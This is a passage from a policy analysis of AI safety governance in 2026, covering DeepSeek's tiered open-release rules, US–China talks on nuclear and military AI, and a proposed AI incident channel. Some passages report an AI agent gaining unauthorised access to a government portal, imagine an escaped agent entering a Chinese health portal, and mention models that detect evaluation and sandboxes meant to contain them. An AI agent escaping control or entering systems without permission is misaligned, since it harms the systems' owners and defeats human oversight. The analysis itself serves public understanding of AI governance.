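The most specific limits on open release come from a company, DeepSeek, which had received an F in the July safety index. On 3 December it published a summary of its policy on systemic risks, covering cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. DeepSeek says it will keep publishing weights, but a model it approves for online use will need separate approval for open release.

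刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策*, explains how the company will sort its models in each of the four areas:

- L1 models are less capable than the best open-weight model. DeepSeek can publish them after the usual safety assessment.
- L2 models match or beat the best open-weight model but not the best closed ones. They need further analysis, stronger safeguards and the approval of an ethics committee.
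- L3 models match or beat the best closed ones. DeepSeek will publish them only if the remaining risk is well short of a red line, and the committee must approve these too.

DeepSeek promises to test every model without its server filters before publishing it. Such a test is closer to what people who download the model will experience than a test of the online service, although a determined attacker would also remove the model's refusals. DeepSeek's committee will have at least seven members from the company's own departments and will invite outside experts when necessary. Liu doubts that companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with their commercial interests.

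Even if DeepSeek keeps its promise, the limits will change. Suppose a less careful company publishes a model that is better at hacking than any other open model. DeepSeek could then treat a slightly weaker model of its own as L1 and publish it with the least scrutiny, though it would be just as dangerous as before. This is somewhat logical, because criminals could already download the stronger model. But it lets the least careful developer set the standard for the others, which a fixed limit on hacking ability would prevent.

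## Third dispute: can China and the United States agree on joint guardrails?

If the least careful developer sets the standard for the rest, one government can't solve the problem alone. China could stop its companies from publishing models that are good at hacking, but attackers could still use American ones, and vice versa. By early December 2026, the two governments had agreed that people must control the use of nuclear weapons, that officials should hold talks on AI, and that there should be a channel for reporting AI incidents. None of these agreements, as published, limits what a model may be able to do.

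### What the two governments have agreed

Chinese and American officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. That November, at a summit in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), the talks then lapsed because the second round never got onto the agenda after Trump returned to office.

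The nuclear statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It leaves armies free to use AI in earlier steps, such as spotting missiles or choosing targets. Suppose an AI warning system wrongly reports an attack and a president has ten minutes to respond. A human would still make the decision, as the two leaders promised, but might base it on the machine's mistake.

Trump and Xi revived the talks in Beijing in May 2026. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society thinks it helped that Anthropic had restricted access to its Mythos model a month earlier. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, she writes that Chinese officials first suspected American hype, then began to worry that their own networks were exposed.

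Progress over the summer was slow. In July the consultant Paul Triolo expected the first round of talks to settle only basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent added AI to their trade talks in New York on 20 September. Xi's state visit to Washington later that week produced the incident channel.

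The two sides have described these meetings differently:

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Talks on guardrails, and a protocol to keep powerful models from non-state actors | "Constructive exchanges" and an agreement to start government talks on AI |
| Washington, September 2026 | A "Super Intelligence" dialogue and a channel for "SI incidents" | An AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents |
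| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans must be involved in major military action | The two countries should work together against AI security risks and keep AI under human control |

The records of the Washington summit match most closely. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical except for the name of the technology. The White House said the leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) uses only "artificial intelligence", so the Chinese government evidently didn't feel bound by this. The difference is harmless as long as both sides mean all AI, but if it appeared in a treaty, a lawyer might later argue that "super intelligence" covers only systems beyond human ability.

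Both governments said the next exchange would take place in November. Neither published a detailed agreement at the summit, and ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) describes the one-page Chinese statement as "light on details". As the visit ended, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the leaders had finished without a formal AI agreement. The White House released its fact sheet a few hours later, but that description still seems fair, because a plan to create a channel places few duties on anyone.

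### Two accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". AsiaOne also quotes him as saying that no "major military operation" should start without a human involved.

Bessent's two versions are different rules. A ship's defences may have only seconds to shoot down a missile, and firing at it is a military decision but hardly a major operation. The first version would require a person to take part, while the second would let the ship fire by itself. The second version also barely covers what happens after an operation starts. A general could approve an attack and then leave a swarm of drones to choose its own targets for days.

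The official Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), mentions neither version. It reports that Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's security risks and keep AI "always" under human control, and that Trump called for more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence. It also covers fentanyl, online fraud and Taiwan, but not military AI or joint guardrails.

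Bessent may still be right despite the omission, because Xi may have accepted the idea in private without wanting to announce it. Bessent may also have turned a general remark about human control into a specific military promise. Either way, the evidence for a Shenzhen agreement is weaker than the evidence for the Lima one, which both governments put in writing.

Trump also ruled out a broader deal at the same summit. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reports his warning that regulation could hamper innovation. His position doesn't contradict what Bessent described, because rules for the military need not slow down software companies. But it leaves little room for joint limits on the models companies build.

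### How an incident channel could work

The closest thing to a published description of the channel comes from the New York talks, where officials discussed sharing information about AI risks and giving early warning of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. The summit statements do not specify which offices would make or answer the calls, what counts as an incident, how quickly a government must report one or what it must disclose.

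ChinaTechNews compares the channel to a nuclear hotline in its headline. The comparison is a little misleading, since a government knows whether it has launched a missile, but it may not know that a company's agent has escaped. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal. Suppose that an American company's agent gets into a health insurance portal in Sichuan instead. A working channel might handle it like this:

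1. The company discovers the problem and tells the US government. No federal law on frontier AI requires this, so the first step depends on the company's honesty or on state law.
2. A duty officer in Washington contacts a counterpart in Beijing. The officer says which systems the agent has reached, when it got in, whether it is still running and that nobody in the government ordered it.
3. The American side sends technical traces, such as the internet addresses and accounts the agent used. Chinese engineers can then look for it on other networks.
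4. Beijing confirms what its engineers have found and asks the company to cut off the agent's computing power.
5. Both sides agree on what to say in public, and exchange a fuller report some weeks later.

The second step needs people who understand computer intrusions. Bessent and He negotiate tariffs, and neither runs a team that responds to cyberattacks. CAISI and the Cyberspace Administration of China would be plausible contacts for the technical details, but a dangerous case would also need someone with access to the president or the Party leadership.

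#### What each side would reveal

In this example, the Americans would have to admit that one of their companies had lost control of an agent. Chinese experts could also learn something about how the agent works from the traces, though the company could keep its model weights and training data private. The Chinese would reveal which network the agent had entered and how long they took to notice, which would be useful to an American spy agency.

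This is a good reason to start small. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports a proposal by Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, for "selective sharing". The two sides would begin by sharing limited information about worrying incidents, some of it already public, and expand the arrangement as they gained experience. They could, for instance, discuss the Hugging Face break-in without disclosing secrets, because the company has published an account of it.

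Calling to say "it was an accident" is not enough to prevent a crisis, because an attacker would say the same. Sharing the technical traces makes the claim more believable. A spy agency that had broken in on purpose would be reluctant to share accurate traces, because they would show the victim where to look and the agency would lose its access.

#### Accidents, crimes and unanswered calls

The governments may also disagree about which cases belong in the channel. According to the Washington Examiner, the Trump administration pressed Anthropic to disable two of its Claude models worldwide after a hacking incident linked to China. American officials would probably want Beijing to answer questions about a case like this. Chinese officials might treat the questions as an accusation of spying, which they routinely reject, rather than a report of an AI incident. But at the Washington summit Xi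 spoke of guarding against "misuse or malicious use", so he didn't limit cooperation to accidents.

If a criminal in a third country attacks an American bank with a Chinese open-weight model, Beijing may know no more about the attacker than Washington does. A call could still help if it convinced the Americans that the Chinese government was not responsible.

The channel is also useless if nobody answers. In February 2023, after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary. The two governments agreed in September 2026 to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, which might make a repeat less likely. Kelly and her colleagues want the two countries to develop "a habit of talking" before the first AI crisis. A monthly test call would be an easy way to begin.

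### China's position on military AI

China says in general terms that people should control weapons, and it repeated this in its arms control white paper of November 2025. Its position on what to prohibit is much narrower. In a working paper for UN talks in July 2022, Chinese diplomats separated "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which countries should ban, from "acceptable" ones, which they should regulate. An unacceptable weapon has five features:

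- It is lethal.
- It operates without human control during the whole task.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills regardless of conditions and targets.
- It learns by itself and expands its abilities beyond what people expect.

On the most natural reading, a weapon must have all five features to be banned. Few generals would want such a weapon, since it might attack their own troops and they couldn't switch it off. A drone that finds and kills people without human approval would not be banned if it had an off switch or could tell soldiers from civilians. In 2018, Chinese diplomats also said they supported a ban on the use of fully autonomous weapons, but not on their development.

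China would therefore give up very little under the proposal, which allows nearly every AI weapon an army is likely to build. China has also been cautious about commitments that other countries draft. In September 2024, about 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed a "blueprint" for responsible military AI at a conference in Seoul. China attended but did not endorse it.

If Xi did accept the rule that Bessent described, China has gone further than its own proposed ban. Bessent's rule would require a person to take part in starting any major operation, even if the weapons had an off switch. Accepting that would be a concession, which is another reason to want the acceptance recorded in a Chinese document.

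Even a written rule would leave the meaning of "involved" open. An officer might approve 500 targets a day from a list that an AI system has prepared. At one minute each, this would take more than eight hours and leave little time to check anything. Both governments could call this human involvement. A stricter rule might require the officer to have certain information and enough time to refuse, but outsiders could not easily tell whether an army obeyed it in a war.

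### The proposal to slow down together

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a "worldwide pacing of the frontier". He predicted that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to 12 months unless researchers agreed to slow down. He wrote that global pacing "will require cooperation with China". OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk later endorsed the essay.

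Amodei also wanted the United States to stay ahead of China. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that in his essay he asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the machines that make them, and to act against smuggling and remote access to foreign data centres. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) quotes his warning that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger for the United States and the world".

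These two aims are compatible from an American point of view, because a country that is well ahead can slow down to make its models safer without losing its lead, as long as its rival can't buy the chips to catch up. They are much harder for China to reconcile, because it would have to help the leading companies slow down safely while accepting limits designed to keep it behind.

#### The Chinese response

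The Global Times, a state-backed newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook" and said the essay's real aim was to curb China's AI development. Its editorial acknowledged that the essay might look like a rational statement about safety, according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026). Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, said more generally that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance and that all parties should work together.

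Anthropic's earlier statements make the suspicion easy to understand. On 14 May, while Trump was in Beijing, the company published an essay on two possible futures for 2028. It argued that democracies must lead in AI and that they already have a substantial advantage in computing power, which they should not squander. A Chinese official who had read the May essay would probably have seen the September one as a second attempt at the same goal.

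Still, the Chinese government did not reject the concerns behind the proposal. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI saw "more common ground than people might assume", according to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026). He pointed to version 3.0 of TC260's Framework, which came out two days after the essay and covers several of the same dangers. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia said that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause on terms set by American companies. Both views can be right, because a country may share a concern but distrust whoever proposes the solution.

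#### Each side suspects the other would gain

Trump disliked the idea too. He said that "whoever wins AI, wins", and dismissed fears of extinction as a "sick conspiracy" to give China an advantage. Chinese officials and state media suspected a plot to help the United States. Bessent had already said on 8 September that America couldn't pause "because the Chinese won't pause". The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, argued that the administration should at least raise the subject with China. That is sensible, because it is hard to test Bessent's claim without asking China.

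A pause would probably favour the country in the lead, because it would freeze the gap. How much China would lose depends on the size of that gap. Bloomberg Intelligence estimated in October that the top Chinese models were about 3% behind their American rivals on benchmark scores, down from about 15% earlier in the year. The gap was probably larger, because CAISI estimated from tests in May that DeepSeek's best model was about eight months behind. But as Chinese models catch up, China gives up less by accepting a freeze and the United States gives up more, so there may never be a time when both want one.

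### What stands in the way

#### Checking that the other side complies

A limit on training would be hard to verify because much of the evidence is inside private data centres. Inspectors could count chips and measure how much electricity a building uses, but this would show only how much computing takes place. To learn whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions, they would need to see what is running on them, which could expose trade secrets and perhaps military work.

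Monitoring devices inside the chips might do some of this without inspectors, but Chinese officials would have strong reasons to distrust any that came from America, and could see them as spyware. Under rules of January 2026, Nvidia's H200 chips must pass through the United States for testing on their way to China, and researchers at Fudan University write that this has already raised Chinese concerns about tampering and backdoors.

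James Andrew Lewis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, told the Brookings meeting that arms control was not a suitable model at this stage. He said the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data needed for such negotiations. He thought standards, principles and guidelines were more realistic subjects for talks.

#### Distrust over technology

American chip restrictions and complaints about distillation make every proposal look like an attempt to gain an advantage in AI. Chinese commentators said in July that Washington wanted AI talks because it feared losing its lead, according to Asia Times. Bessent has said that the United States can hold talks because it is ahead. If each government thinks the other is negotiating from weakness, neither has much reason to offer concessions.

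The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that this competition has already held back an international safety framework. That seems right for broad agreements, but narrower ones have survived so far. Trump and Xi still met in Shenzhen three days after the US Commerce Department moved to tighten its chip restrictions. Bessent said afterwards that the competition would not affect the military understanding.

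#### The United Nations or a deal between two

On 28 September a journalist asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry whether talks with the United States would be a sufficient framework for governing AI worldwide. Guo replied that the UN should be the "main channel", according to Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Guo also said China was willing to keep talking to Washington and called the bilateral talks an important path towards AI that benefits everyone.

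In May, Bessent described a different sequence, in which the United States would put its own best practices and values into AI models and then "roll those out to the world". China would be unlikely to accept a bilateral agreement as the first step in that plan.

This dispute matters little for an incident channel, because two governments can answer each other's calls without going through the UN. It would matter more for a rule that third countries have to follow. China would want those countries to help write it, perhaps through the UN or the new cooperation organisation in Shanghai, while Trump opposes global regulation altogether.

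### The case for narrow agreements

Narrow agreements can work because they don't require the two countries to trust each other or stop competing. Neither government wants a terrorist to get help with a biological weapon or a criminal to shut down its banks. In May Bessent described the planned protocol as a way to make sure "non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". It could commit both sides to protecting model weights from theft, and each would benefit from keeping its promise even if the other cheated.

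An incident channel has the same advantage. A country that warns its rival about a runaway agent reduces the risk that the rival will mistake the agent for an attack and retaliate. The rival can also partly verify the warning by having its engineers look for the agent in the reported location.

The two countries could also hold technical exchanges. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested at the Brookings meeting that experts could discuss how to test for loss of control, how to test models that notice when someone is evaluating them, and how to build sandboxes that actually contain them. None of this requires either country to accept a binding limit. If an American laboratory learned from a Chinese laboratory how to build a better sandbox, it would lose nothing, and the Chinese public would be safer from American AI agents.

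Triolo goes further, proposing that Washington consider bringing China under a "protective umbrella" for defensive uses of powerful models. For example, Chinese power companies might get supervised help finding flaws in their systems. This would address the complaint of China's security officials that American companies decide who can use the best tools. It would also be the hardest of these ideas to persuade Congress to accept, because using a model to help a Chinese power company find flaws in its grid would create a record that American intelligence agencies would want to see.

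Chan thinks even limited talks are useful if they are official. Chinese experts and companies need a "green light from the top" before they can discuss sensitive subjects with Americans, and Xi has now given one.

### The case that the agreements are empty

A critic can point out that the two governments have mostly promised things they would do anyway, such as not letting a computer decide on a nuclear war. Talks don't commit either government to a result, and a channel can exist for years without carrying an important message. None of the published commitments would have stopped a company from training or releasing a model in 2026.

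The promises are also fragile. The Geneva talks lapsed after a change of president in Washington, although both sides had called them useful. The September 2015 cyber agreement between Xi and Barack Obama is an even more discouraging precedent. They promised that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets for its companies, and they set up a hotline. Within three years, American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise.

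Weak agreements might do harm if they let leaders claim to have dealt with the danger. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment said in September that neither government seemed ready for a real loss-of-control incident. The two governments could use a communication channel to report that an AI agent has escaped, but someone would still need to know how to stop it.

The critics are right about what the agreements have achieved so far, but they are less convincing when they dismiss the incident channel. Its main purpose is to prevent a misunderstanding, which it could do without limiting any model, so it would be worth having even if the two countries never agreed on anything else. The military understanding has little substance until China confirms it and both sides explain what human involvement means.

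Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Trade may take up most of their time, since AsiaOne reports that tariff cuts and the future of the tariff truce are unsettled. In Shenzhen they also agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole, which would be a natural place to add the missing details: which offices run the incident channel, what counts as an incident and when the first test call will take place. The two governments could also publish the same sentence on military AI in both languages, as they did for nuclear weapons in 2024.
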